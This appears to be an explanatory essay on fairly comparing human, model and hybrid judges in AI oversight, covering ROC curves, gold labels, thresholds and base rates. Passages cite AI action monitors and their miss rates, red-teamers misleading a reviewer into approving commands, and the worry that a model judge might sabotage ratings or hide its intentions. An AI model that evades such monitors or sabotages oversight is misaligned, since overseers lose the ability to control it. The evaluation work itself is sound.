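# Comparing human, model and hybrid judges fairly when validating AI oversight

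## What is being compared when judges are compared

AI oversight is the work of checking what AI systems write and do. The judge is the person or system that gives the verdict, for example on whether a chatbot's answer is true, whether a piece of code is sound, or whether an agent (an AI system that acts on a computer instead of only answering questions) is about to delete files its user wanted to keep. Increasingly the judge is an AI model, and developers defend replacing people with models by citing direct comparisons in which the model scores higher.

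Developers turn to model judges because human judges are scarce and because they may lack the skill to judge the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two standard definitions of the research field of "scalable oversight", one for each problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) wrote about making good use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) wrote about supervising systems that may "outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". A model that judges slightly worse than people can still be a sensible choice if people are merely scarce. But if people lack the skill, developers need evidence that the model judges better than they do, because otherwise it doesn't help.

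### The three kinds of judge and their uses

Developers need verdicts for training, evaluation and monitoring. In training, a model learns from verdicts on its answers, so a judge that passes plausible falsehoods rewards them. In evaluation, verdicts become a published score. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, had experts compare unlabelled AI and human deliverables from their own occupations. In monitoring, verdicts block actions or raise alarms while a system is running. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default required the user's approval before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic began giving that decision to a model by default on several plans.

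A human judge is a person or a panel, and a model judge is an AI model with instructions and often a search engine. A hybrid judge combines the two, either by merging their verdicts under a rule or by showing people a model's help before they decide. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested all of these on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot. Individual crowd workers correctly judged whether a sentence was true 75.1% of the time. Their pooled verdicts were correct 80.6% of the time, and a model with web search was correct 87.7% of the time. A hybrid reached 89.3% by using the model's verdict wherever its confidence exceeded 0.62 and the people's pooled verdict on the other 280 sentences. These results rank four procedures on one set of sentences, not people and machines in general.

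Validating a judge means checking its verdicts against answers we have some reason to trust. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe the usual routine for model judges. Several people rate each item, the evaluators combine those ratings into one "gold label", and then they count how often the model matches it. A gold label is the answer the evaluators treat as correct. It may be wrong, and on some questions reasonable people dispute it.

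### A worked example

In a simple example, experts check 100 sentences from a chatbot's answers and find 20 false and 80 true. Their findings are the gold labels. The base rate is the share of items that really contain the problem, here 20%. A judge then reads the same sentences and flags the ones it believes are false.

| | Gold label: false | Gold label: true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 14 | 8 | 22 |
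| Judge passes | 6 | 72 | 78 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Four rates come out of this table, each with its own denominator:

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (14 + 72) / 100 = 86%.
- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of false sentences that the judge flags: 14 / 20 = 70%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of true sentences that it wrongly flags: 8 / 80 = 10%.
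- The share of flags that are right, also called precision, is 14 / 22, or about 64%.

A judge that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 80% on these sentences and would catch nothing, which is why accuracy needs the TPR and FPR beside it. The danger is real enough. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 model judges checked whether labels were valid. All 14 recognised about 58% of the valid labels, but only 2% of the invalid ones, and 26% of the invalid labels got past every judge. On a test set made up mostly of valid labels, such judges would look excellent. (Precision has a trap of its own: it falls as problems get rarer, even if the judge is exactly as good as before.)

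The table also depends on the judge's threshold, which is how suspicious a sentence must seem before the judge flags it. Suppose the same judge lowers its threshold and now catches 18 of the 20 false sentences, but also flags 24 true ones. TPR rises to 90% and FPR to 30%, while accuracy drops to 74% and precision to 43%. The judge can still tell true from false as well as before, because it has only moved along its ROC curve, the line of all the TPR and FPR pairs it can reach by changing its threshold.

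Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* has a real trade of this sort. A fast first filter, with instructions to err on the side of blocking, wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 "overeager" ones, in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. Anthropic then added a slower second look at whatever the filter had flagged. False alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. (Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 9% to 30%.)

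Pooling several judges' verdicts can also raise accuracy. Suppose three people judge every sentence, and the verdict that most of them give is taken as the majority vote. If each has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10%, and their mistakes are independent, the majority catches a false sentence with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78%. It wrongly flags a true one with probability 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or about 3%. Accuracy rises from 86% to 93%, although no individual judge has improved. Real people tend to make mistakes on the same items, so they gain less from pooling. Five independent judges who each had a 75% chance of being right on every item would reach about 90% by majority vote, but the crowd workers in Jain and colleagues' study, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence, reached 80.6%.

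### The parts of a comparison

Any comparison of judges fixes seven things: the items, the gold labels, the people, the model and its prompt, the time and tools each side gets, the rule for pooling verdicts, and the score. A mismatch in any of them can bias the result.

The choice of test items can bias a comparison between judges. The Anthropic classifier that missed 17% of the real overeager actions missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, so a test built from synthetic leaks would overstate how well it catches real overeager actions. A test built from the real actions would instead favour human approvers. Those actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangers that nobody noticed.

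Gold labels favour whichever side helped produce them. A commentary, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticises a study that compared commercial software with radiologists and used the median opinion of the radiologists and the software together as the truth. The software was therefore scored partly against its own opinions, which the commentary calls "a form of circular logic".

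A model looks better when it is compared with untrained people. Jain and colleagues recruited crowd workers whom the recruitment platform had filtered for general competence but not for fact-checking skill, and compared them with a model the researchers had trained on expert demonstrations of the task. When they returned to the same pool after it had had some practice, individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, so "human performance" on this task depends on how much practice the people have had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. In *Position* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support robust claims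 of "super-human" performance.

A model judge's results also depend on its setup, because a model is always tested with a particular prompt. The two stages of Anthropic's classifier, for example, differ only in the last instruction of their prompts. If a developer rewrites the prompt many times while looking at the test items, the model gets an advantage that no human participant gets. Using an old model with a careless prompt favors the human participants instead.

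Judges with more time or tools have an advantage, so in a comparison, a person in a hurry is a different judge from a person with an hour to spare. The crowd workers in Jain and colleagues' study could search the web, as the model could, but they got through about 25 sentences an hour, less than two and a half minutes each. The expert graders in Patwardhan and colleagues' study averaged over an hour per comparison.

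Pooling judgments on just one side of a comparison favours that side. The DeepMind model's verdict was a majority vote over 50 samples, excluding any that failed a format check. The model leads single crowd workers by 12.6 points and the workers' majority vote by 7.1.

Details of scoring can make a comparison between judges unfair. Jain and colleagues marked "can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. People could choose that option, but the model always chose a side, so the rule could lower only the people's scores. A study that gave credit for honest doubt would report a smaller gap between them, though one might defend the rule on the grounds that an overseer who doesn't reach a judgment is not much use.

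### Accuracy, cost and trust

The claim that models are now "better judges" can mean that they are more accurate on a test set, that they give more useful judgment per hour or per dollar, or that people should rely on them in actual use. One of these can be true when another is false.

Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to imitate their expert graders. On the test set, it agreed with an expert on 66% of comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other on 71%. The model is also faster and cheaper than a professional, who needs more than an hour. OpenAI released it for public use for those reasons, but stated that it does not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

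Cost also covers what happens after a flag. OpenAI, writing about a code-review model, values a proposed finding as the chance that it is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost for a person to verify it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the damage from a false alarm. For the 100 sentences, if each check costs 2 units, each false alarm costs another 3, and each caught falsehood saves 10, the judge with 22 flags is worth 14 × 10 − 22 × 2 − 8 × 3 = 72 units. With the lower threshold and 42 flags, it is worth only 24. If a caught falsehood saves 50 units instead, the values become 632 and 744, so the judge is worth more with the lower threshold, despite its worse accuracy.

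Deciding from a table whether to trust a judge in use is harder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters swapped one permission request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap in TPR is very large, but Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either side in this experiment, and a judge that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers were also working in an environment built for the study, without their own code at stake, and did not know which behaviour the study was measuring. The result is good evidence that people who click through prompts miss many dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence about an engineer who is guarding a live database. Anthropic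 still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In an earlier engineering post, it says that whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against", since it is a clear improvement for users who had switched all checks off but arguably a step back for those who read every request with care.

A judge also has to be trustworthy on cases designed to fool it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode. It approved 99.1% of real requests and refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager ones, yet attackers working for OpenAI still found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The paper warns against treating it as a security guarantee, or as protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Jain and colleagues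 worry that the judge itself, if it is a capable enough model, might sabotage the rating process, and they note that society has far more experience guarding against untrustworthy people than against untrustworthy models. An average over a test set can't rule out these failures, because an adversary chooses the cases.

### When people supply the gold labels

When human verdicts are the gold labels, a comparison cannot show that a model is better than the humans who made them. This limit matters most in oversight. If the experts in the 100-sentence example had missed four falsehoods, 24 sentences would really be false. A perfect judge would flag all 24, but scored against the gold labels it would have four false alarms and an accuracy of 96%. The experts would score 100% against their own labels, and so would a model that copied their mistakes. The DeepMind model could outscore crowd workers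 because the gold labels came from a separate pool of people with special training in fact-checking, but the same data cannot show that it outscores that pool.

Monitoring has the same problem. According to the trade outlet IT Brief UK, OpenAI says that the model monitoring its internal coding agents flagged every incident that employees had reported, as well as others they had not. If employee reports were the gold labels, all the additional flags would count as false alarms. A flag could be counted as correct only after someone reviewed the case again and agreed with it.

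Evaluators often respond by using the agreement between people as the yardstick. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, reports that its model rater agreed with experts on 96.2% of pass-or-fail verdicts, against a "ceiling" of 99.8% between experts. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With 57.6% expected by chance, the model rater's kappa is (0.962 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576), or about 0.91. The experts were nearly unanimous because the criteria were factual checks. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) used a vaguer criterion, whether a model had held its position or given way under a user's attack. Kappa was 0.405 to 0.469 between the model judge and people, and 0.395 between two people, on just 30 shared items. The paper attributes this to ambiguous cases rather than a faulty judge, which is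 plausible. But even if a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, that doesn't show who is right when they differ.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) offers a partial solution. If annotators tend to be right on the same items, any two of them must agree at least as often as the product of their accuracies, so their average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their average agreement. For ten annotators, any two of whom agree on 75% of items, the bound is about 88% (the formula counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves). The model's agreement with the pooled labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy, provided that, where the pooled label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Leaving sampling error aside, a model that matches the pooled labels on 91% of items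 would then beat the average annotator, but this would not show that it beats the pooled labels. The condition on the model is also a strong assumption when the model was trained on human labels, because it may well have learned to make the same mistakes as the humans.

The other option is to get the labels from a source other than human judgment. Anthropic's experimenters knew which commands were dangerous because they had planted them. In medicine, a better instrument can sometimes supply the label. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) covers 44 studies of AI that detects inflammation around tooth roots in dental images. In 34 of them, the gold label was a human reading of the same image or had no identifiable source. One commercial platform found 92.3% of the lesions that human readers of the same image had agreed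 on, but only 47.9% of those that a three-dimensional scan revealed, although the two tests may have differed in more than their labels. No comparable check exists for much of what AI systems now produce, and Jain and colleagues expect expert gold labels to become harder to collect as the models improve.

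## Separating skill from threshold

Even with gold labels that everyone trusts, the share of problems a judge catches depends both on how well it can tell problem items from sound ones (its skill) and on how readily it flags items (its threshold). People who compare judges usually want to compare skill, but a difference in threshold can look the same as a difference in skill. Signal detection theory offers a way to measure the two separately.

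### The signal detection model

The model treats a judge's impression of how suspicious an item is as a number. Sound items vary in how suspicious they look, so their scores form a bell curve. Problem items form a second bell curve, centred on a higher score, and the two curves overlap. In the simplest version, both curves have the same standard deviation, and d-prime is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations. A judge with a d-prime of 0 is guessing, while at a d-prime of 3 the curves barely overlap.

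The threshold is a cut across this scale, so TPR is the part of the problem curve that lies above the cut, and FPR is the part of the sound curve that does. If the sound curve has its peak at 0 and the cut is at c, then

FPR = Φ(−c) and TPR = Φ(d-prime − c),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Let z be the reverse operation, which turns a share back into a position on the scale. Subtracting one rate's position from the other's removes c and leaves only the skill:

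d-prime = z(TPR) − z(FPR).

The judge of the 100 chatbot sentences had a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10%, so its d-prime was 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. After it lowered its threshold, the rates rose to 90% and 30%, but its d-prime was still 1.28 + 0.52, or about 1.8.

Moving the threshold from one end of the scale to the other traces out the ROC curve. Under this model, the area under the curve (AUC) is Φ(d-prime / √2), or 0.76 for a d-prime of 1, 0.92 for 2 and 0.98 for 3.

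Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, but that isn't enough to calculate their d-prime, because the formula also needs the share of ordinary commands they refused. Their d-prime was about 2.0 if they refused one ordinary command in 1,000, but about 1.2 if they refused one in 100.

Real suspicion scores needn't form two bell curves of equal width. If one judge's scores for problem items vary much more than another's, the two ROC curves can cross, so that one judge is better at low false positive rates and the other at high ones. No single number can rank them then. The AUC hides this, because it gives weight to thresholds that no one would use. (A monitor that interrupts half of all ordinary actions is useless, however many dangerous ones it catches.)

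### One point against a whole curve

Evaluators can plot a whole ROC curve for a model that scores each item, because they can apply any cut-off to the scores. A person's yes-or-no answers give them only one point, so they have to guess the rest of the curve.

A recent claim about peer review shows how easily a threshold can be mistaken for skill. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, has built a system that writes and reviews machine learning papers. The company advertises that the system's reviewer had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and TPR) that exceeded the agreement between human reviewers. The numbers come from *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026). For the human side, the paper used an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, where two independent committees judged the same submissions and one committee's decisions served as gold labels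 for the other's. "Flagging" a paper here means accepting it.

| | TPR | FPR | F1 | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, 2021 papers | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Model, 2025 papers | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The d-primes calculated from the published rates are equal. The model just accepted far more papers, good and bad. Its test set also contained a larger share of accepted papers (44% against 27%), which by itself raises F1. At 27%, the model's F1 would have been about 0.51. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two sets could explain the model's higher F1. Their more modest claim, that the model performs about as well as human reviewers, fits these numbers well.

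When the same team added an instruction to reject when unsure, the model wrongly accepted 18% of rejected papers instead of 45%, but its TPR fell from 0.85 to 0.59, and its d-prime hardly changed, from 1.16 to 1.14. Told to accept when unsure, it accepted 88% of the rejected papers and nearly all of the good ones, which is about what a judge with a d-prime of 1.15 would do at such a lenient threshold. All three prompts seem to lie on the same ROC curve, yet the paper's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56 under the lenient prompt. The drop seems to come from how the team calculated AUC. For each of these three prompts, the published figure matches (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2, the area under two straight lines that meet at a single point. An AUC calculated this way changes with the threshold, so it can't measure skill separately, which is what people want an AUC for.

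People can supply a real curve if they give graded answers, as conference reviewers routinely do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) analyzed 8,015 ICLR 2026 submissions that each had at least one human-written and one AI-written review. The average human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for the average AI score. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUCs were closer, at 0.798 and 0.751, so part of the human lead probably came from averaging over more scores. The acceptance decisions also weren't independent gold labels, because the people who made them could read the reviews.

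In most medical work, doctors don't give graded answers. The radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner, in a blog post called *Docs are ROCs*, objects to studies that make doctors rate their confidence on a scale they would never use at work. He notes that their ratings tend to cluster at the two ends of the scale and do not correspond to the thresholds at which they act. He cites a meta-analysis of 51 imaging studies that all collected such ratings, although 31 involved tasks for which clinicians normally give none.

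### The averaging error

If each person supplies one point, summarising a group by averaging their TPRs and their FPRs makes the group look worse than its members. For example, two readers of medical scans, one strict and one lenient, might both have a d-prime of 2 and be compared with a model whose d-prime is 1.6.

| | TPR | FPR | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reader | 0.48 | 0.02 | 2.0 |
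| Lenient reader | 0.98 | 0.52 | 2.0 |
| Average of the two readers | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.2 |
| Model, at the average FPR | 0.84 | 0.27 | 1.6 |

Both readers are better than the model when compared at the same FPR. At the strict reader's FPR of 0.02, the model would catch only 33% of problems against the reader's 48%, and at the lenient reader's FPR it would catch 95% against 98%. Averaging the two readers makes the model look better than them, because at an FPR of 0.27 the model catches 84% of problems and the "average reader" 73%.

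The error arises because an ROC curve bows towards the top left corner of the graph, where TPR is high and FPR is low. The average of two points on the curve is the midpoint of the straight line between them, which lies below the curve. The model's curve doesn't have this error because it isn't averaged. The size of the error depends on how far apart the readers' thresholds are. Two readers with a d-prime of 2 and FPRs of 0.10 and 0.20 would average out at a d-prime of 1.95, so the error in that case is small.

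The average point describes how a clinic would perform if it sent each scan to one of the two readers at random. It would catch 73% of problems and wrongly flag 27% of sound scans, and it would do better with the model at that FPR. But the clinic's trouble is that the two readers use different thresholds. If both worked at an FPR of 0.27, they would catch about 92% of problems, and the clinic would have no reason to buy the model.

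### Summary ROC curves and the medical reanalyses

*Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020), the paper that the blog post introduces, applies this criticism to well-known studies of medical AI. It cites a systematic review in which at least 70% of publications comparing clinicians with AI reported plain averages of this kind, or metrics derived from them.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer's remedy is to treat each reader as a study in a meta-analysis. Researchers who combine many studies of one diagnostic test have long faced the same difficulty, since each study gives one pair of rates and the studies differ in threshold. The method starts from each reader's counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes. It then fits a statistical model in which TPR and FPR vary together from reader to reader, usually after converting them to log odds so that the limits at 0 and 1 don't distort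 the fit. A "random effects" version also allows for real differences in skill between readers, in addition to the chance variation that comes from a limited set of cases. The result is a summary ROC curve for the group, with an area that evaluators can compare with the model's AUC and a confidence region that widens when there are few readers or few cases.

| Study | Human readers | Model AUC | Readers' summary AUC |
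|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 22 dermatologists | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) |
| Knee MRI | Radiologists and orthopaedic surgeons | 0.937 (0.895 to 0.980) | 0.953 (0.937 to 0.969) |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 4 radiologists | 0.77 | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.83) |

The skin cancer study is the clearest case of the averaging error. Its published graph placed the average dermatologist inside the model's curve, which indicates worse performance than the model. But only 4 of the 22 dermatologists did worse than that average point, and the summary curve puts the group ahead of the model. For the knee scans, the reanalysis found no significant difference, as the original study had.

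Averaging introduced little error in the pneumonia study, where the average point lay close to the summary curve. The problem was that only four radiologists took the test. The original researchers reported that the model's F1 was significantly better than the radiologists', but their statistics accounted only for chance variation in the choice of X-rays, not in the choice of radiologists. When both are included, the interval for the radiologists' F1 easily includes the model's 0.77.

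Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of these points off published graphs by eye, so the second decimal place deserves little weight. Neither the skin cancer model nor the pneumonia model has its own interval. The researchers had the raw data for only one study, in which 301 dermatologists each judged 28 images. The average points in that study also lay well below the summary curves at every level of experience.

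A summary curve also depends on the shape the statistician assumes. The reanalyses used a "proportional hazards" model, which gives a reader's curve the form TPR = FPR^θ and an area of 1 / (1 + θ). Under the bell-curve model, the strict and lenient readers both have an AUC of 0.92. Under proportional hazards, the same two points give 0.84 for the strict reader and 0.97 for the lenient one. Twenty-two dermatologists allow a better estimate of the curve than one reader does, but only in the region where they operate, and the AUC covers the whole curve. The dermatologists' lead of 0.97 to 0.94 is therefore decent evidence that the model was not better than they were, but weak evidence that it was worse. Oakden-Rayner himself mentions simulations in which summary curves still underestimated performance, and notes that most reader studies use a single set of cases, which makes the results look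 more certain than they are.

A more basic doubt is what a pooled curve represents. *Systematic reviews of medical machine learning* (2026) argues that the AUCs of different models from different studies shouldn't be pooled, because there is no one "true AUC" for the pooled figure to estimate. Readers who took the same test are easier to summarise, but a curve drawn through 22 dermatologists still describes differences between people. A dermatologist told to be stricter would not necessarily move along that curve.

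### Comparing judges at stated costs

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021), in *Human Versus Machine*, press this doubt. A model's owner can choose its threshold freely, they argue, whereas clinicians have one threshold each, which practice has taught them. Their points crowd into the region that suits their work, so any curve for them rests on little or no evidence elsewhere. Merry and colleagues are thinking mainly of evaluators who join the best human points with straight lines and extend those lines to the corners of the graph. That procedure cuts off whatever bulge the human curve would have had in the empty regions, and so underestimates people again. (Clinicians' thresholds may not stay put either: *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) expects radiologists to change theirs once an AI device is sorting cases alongside them, and calls the effect "somewhat understudied".)

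Another common approach is to match one rate. Evaluators set the model's cut-off so that, say, its TPR is 0.90, find people with a similar TPR, and compare false alarm rates. Merry and colleagues consider this the best of the usual methods because it compares one operating point with another. But the researcher picks where to match, and the result can depend on that choice.

They propose comparing judges by what their mistakes would cost. The expected cost per item is

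base rate × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × FPR × cost of a false alarm.

An evaluator works this out for every person and for every cut-off of every model, then records which judge has the lowest total cost over each range of error costs. The evaluator doesn't have to draw a curve for people or average their results. The technique goes back to a 1998 paper by Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi on comparing algorithms, and Merry and colleagues add points for human judges.

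Their example has two models and 15 specialists looking for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in a population where 17.7% have it. They misread their own results because their formula multiplies the cost ratio by the ratio of problem items to sound items, when it should use the ratio of sound items to problem items. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, they recommend Model A, which would misclassify 34% of patients. Specialist C would misclassify 11%, and flagging nobody would misclassify 17.7%. With the ratio corrected, their operating points give the following results.

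| Judge | TPR | FPR | Cheapest when a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.93 | 0.40 | over 15 times as much as a false alarm |
| Specialist A | 0.89 | 0.27 | 9 to 15 times as much |
| Specialist B | 0.83 | 0.15 | 4 to 9 times as much |
| Specialist C | 0.75 | 0.08 | 1.1 to 4 times as much |
| Model B | below 0.75 | below 0.08 | less than 1.1 times as much |

The error doesn't invalidate the method, and the corrected table shows why matching judges at a single false positive rate (FPR) can mislead. A researcher could report that a model won by comparing judges at an FPR of 0.40, or that the specialists won by choosing 0.15. Someone running a screening programme, where a miss may well be ten times as bad as a false alarm, would want Specialist A.

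But the table has its own bias, in favour of people. Specialists A, B and C were included because they did best out of 15 on these images, and some of that was surely luck that wouldn't carry over to a clinic. Merry and colleagues admit that the method does not yet deal with variation in the results, which is a serious gap when each specialist contributes a single point.

### Thresholds chosen on the test data

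When evaluators choose a model's cut-off by looking at the test results, they inflate its score, because the cut-off that does best on a particular test set does so partly by chance. People who have already answered yes or no don't get this advantage, because evaluators can't adjust how strict they were.

*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* gives an idea of the size of the effect. It drew repeated samples from a large population and picked the best cut-off in each. In samples of 100 people, the "best" cut-off ranged from 2 to 21 out of 27, and the TPR was 6.4 percentage points too high on average. In samples of 1,000, the cut-off ranged from 5 to 11, and the TPR was 1.8 percentage points too high on average. With a fixed cut-off of 8, the average results matched the population.

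Changing the cut-off can also raise a headline score with no gain in skill. *The AI Scientist* (2024), an earlier paper on Sakana's system, reported "superhuman F1 Scores" for its reviewer, 0.57 against 0.49 for people. When the same model, GPT-4o, made its own accept-or-reject decisions, its F1 was 0.37. The researchers got to 0.57 by accepting every paper that the model scored 6 or higher, which raised its FPR from 0.04 to 0.31. Its d-prime did not rise. It was about 1.0 before the change and 0.8 after, though the first figure is very uncertain because the model accepted so few bad papers. For another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they had to set the cut-off at 8 because it rated nearly everything too generously.

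The retailer Target has checked how much this kind of fitting matters for a judge in daily use. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a system in which a model scores product recommendations from 1 to 10 and raises an alert when the score is low. They tested several models on 421 recommendations, 77 of which experts had labelled as bad. For each model, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1 on those same 421 items. The cut-offs were 3 for OpenAI's o3, 2 for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 5 for the older Mixtral. Models use the scale differently, so it makes sense to give each its own cut-off, but choosing it on the test items risks the same bias seen in the PHQ-9 samples.

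Nesen and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise, choosing the cut-off on two types of recommendation and testing it on a third. For the three stronger models, the chosen cut-off was the same every time, and F1 changed by less than 0.01. Having only ten possible scores leaves little room for overfitting. They also applied o3's cut-off of 3 to a new task, judging search results, and got an F1 of 0.831, compared with 0.836 for the best possible cut-off.

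That is reassuring about the F1 scores, but the true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) changed considerably. With a cut-off of 3, o3 had a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.13 on recommendations. On search results, its TPR was 0.91 and its FPR was about 0.19, calculated from the published precision. A fixed cut-off therefore doesn't guarantee the same false positive rate on different items.

Prompts mattered more than cut-offs. The team had rewritten the prompt for o3 to get output that software could read reliably and to reduce the number of alerts. When they gave the new prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro, its AUC fell from 0.856 to 0.668. GPT-5's fell from 0.836 to 0.528, which is barely better than guessing. These AUCs come from real scores, so changing the cut-off could not have reversed the drop. The new prompt gave both models worse curves, whereas the extra instructions in the peer-review study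 had only moved the model along its curve.

Even o3 discriminated less well after the prompt change. Its FPR fell from 0.126 to 0.117, but its TPR fell from 0.75 to 0.58. Under the bell-curve model, a slightly stricter threshold with the old prompt would have reached the same FPR with a TPR of about 0.74. Whole-number scores don't allow such a fine adjustment, though, and the team had practical reasons for changing the prompt. If a model is compared with people using a prompt written for another model, the result may reflect little more than the mismatch between prompt and model.

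### A fair rule

Evaluators can avoid most of these errors by setting every threshold before the test, using separate data that resembles the test items, and then reporting both the TPR and the FPR. For a model, this includes fixing the prompt. For people, the nearest equivalent is to tell them in advance how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and to let them practise on items that aren't in the test.

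When the thresholds still differ, evaluators can compare judges at a matched FPR. With several human readers, they should match the model to each reader's FPR separately, compare the two TPRs, and then average the differences. Matched this way, the strict reader leads the model by 15 points and the lenient reader by 3, an average of 9. Averaging the readers first had produced an 11-point lead for the model. Matching reader by reader also means that the researcher doesn't choose the FPR for the comparison, which answers part of Merry and colleagues' objection.

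The comparison needs intervals that account for the choice of both readers and items, and matching false positive rates (FPRs) takes more sound items than one might expect. The judge of the 100 sentences wrongly flagged 8 of 80 true ones, so its real FPR could plausibly be from 5% to 19%. A model with the same skill would catch about 57% of the false sentences at the bottom of that range and 82% at the top. An evaluator who matched the model to the observed 10% could therefore find a sizeable gap between two equally good judges. Monitoring calls for lower FPRs, often well below 1%, at which a test with 80 sound items would usually produce no false alarms and so give the evaluator no usable rate to match.

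## Base rates and confidence

Which of two judges is more accurate can depend on how common problems are, even when an evaluator knows both judges' true and false positive rates exactly. For example, an evaluator might compare a human judge, H, and a model judge, M, first on a test where half of the items contain a problem and then on one where 5% do.

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy at a 50% base rate | Accuracy at a 5% base rate | Share of flags that are right at 5% |
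|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.80 | 0.05 | 87.5% | 94% | 46% |
| M | 0.95 | 0.15 | 90% | 85.5% | 25% |

Neither judge has changed, but accuracy depends on the base rate, p. It equals p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR), which comes to 0.95 − 0.15p for H and 0.85 + 0.10p for M. The two are equal at a base rate of 40%. M is more accurate above that rate and H below it. Evaluators like balanced test sets because these contain plenty of problem items, but most problems that overseers look for are far rarer than 40%.

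Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, though. M catches 15 more of every 100 problems than H does, and wrongly flags 10 more of every 100 sound items. M is therefore the cheaper judge when

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (0.10 / 0.15) × (1 − p) / p.

The right-hand side is 0.67 at a base rate of 50%, 12.7 at 5% and 66 at 1%. A developer whose agent does something dangerous in 1 in 100 actions should choose M only if a miss is at least 66 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true if a miss means a deleted database and a false alarm means a few seconds' delay.

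M also does worse here because its threshold doesn't suit rare problems. Under the bell-curve model, its d-prime is 2.7, slightly better than H's 2.5. If its owner made the threshold stricter to bring M's FPR down to 0.05, its TPR would be about 0.85 and it would beat H at every base rate.

An evaluator who has measured a judge's TPR and FPR on a balanced test can put the real base rate into these formulas instead of running a new test. This works only if both rates stay the same when problems become rare, which they usually don't when the judges are people.

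### How people judge when problems are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, explains that the team gave the images some of the ambiguity and overlap of X-rays, and used untrained volunteers because no radiologist could read thousands of cases in an afternoon. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, got similar results from ten people who looked for a tool among up to 18 objects. They missed 10% of the tools when the base rate was 50%, 19% when it was 10%, and 31% when it was 2%.

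The best evidence on how base rates affect experts comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the normal work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists, slowly enough to keep the base rate at about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session, where the base rate was 50%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

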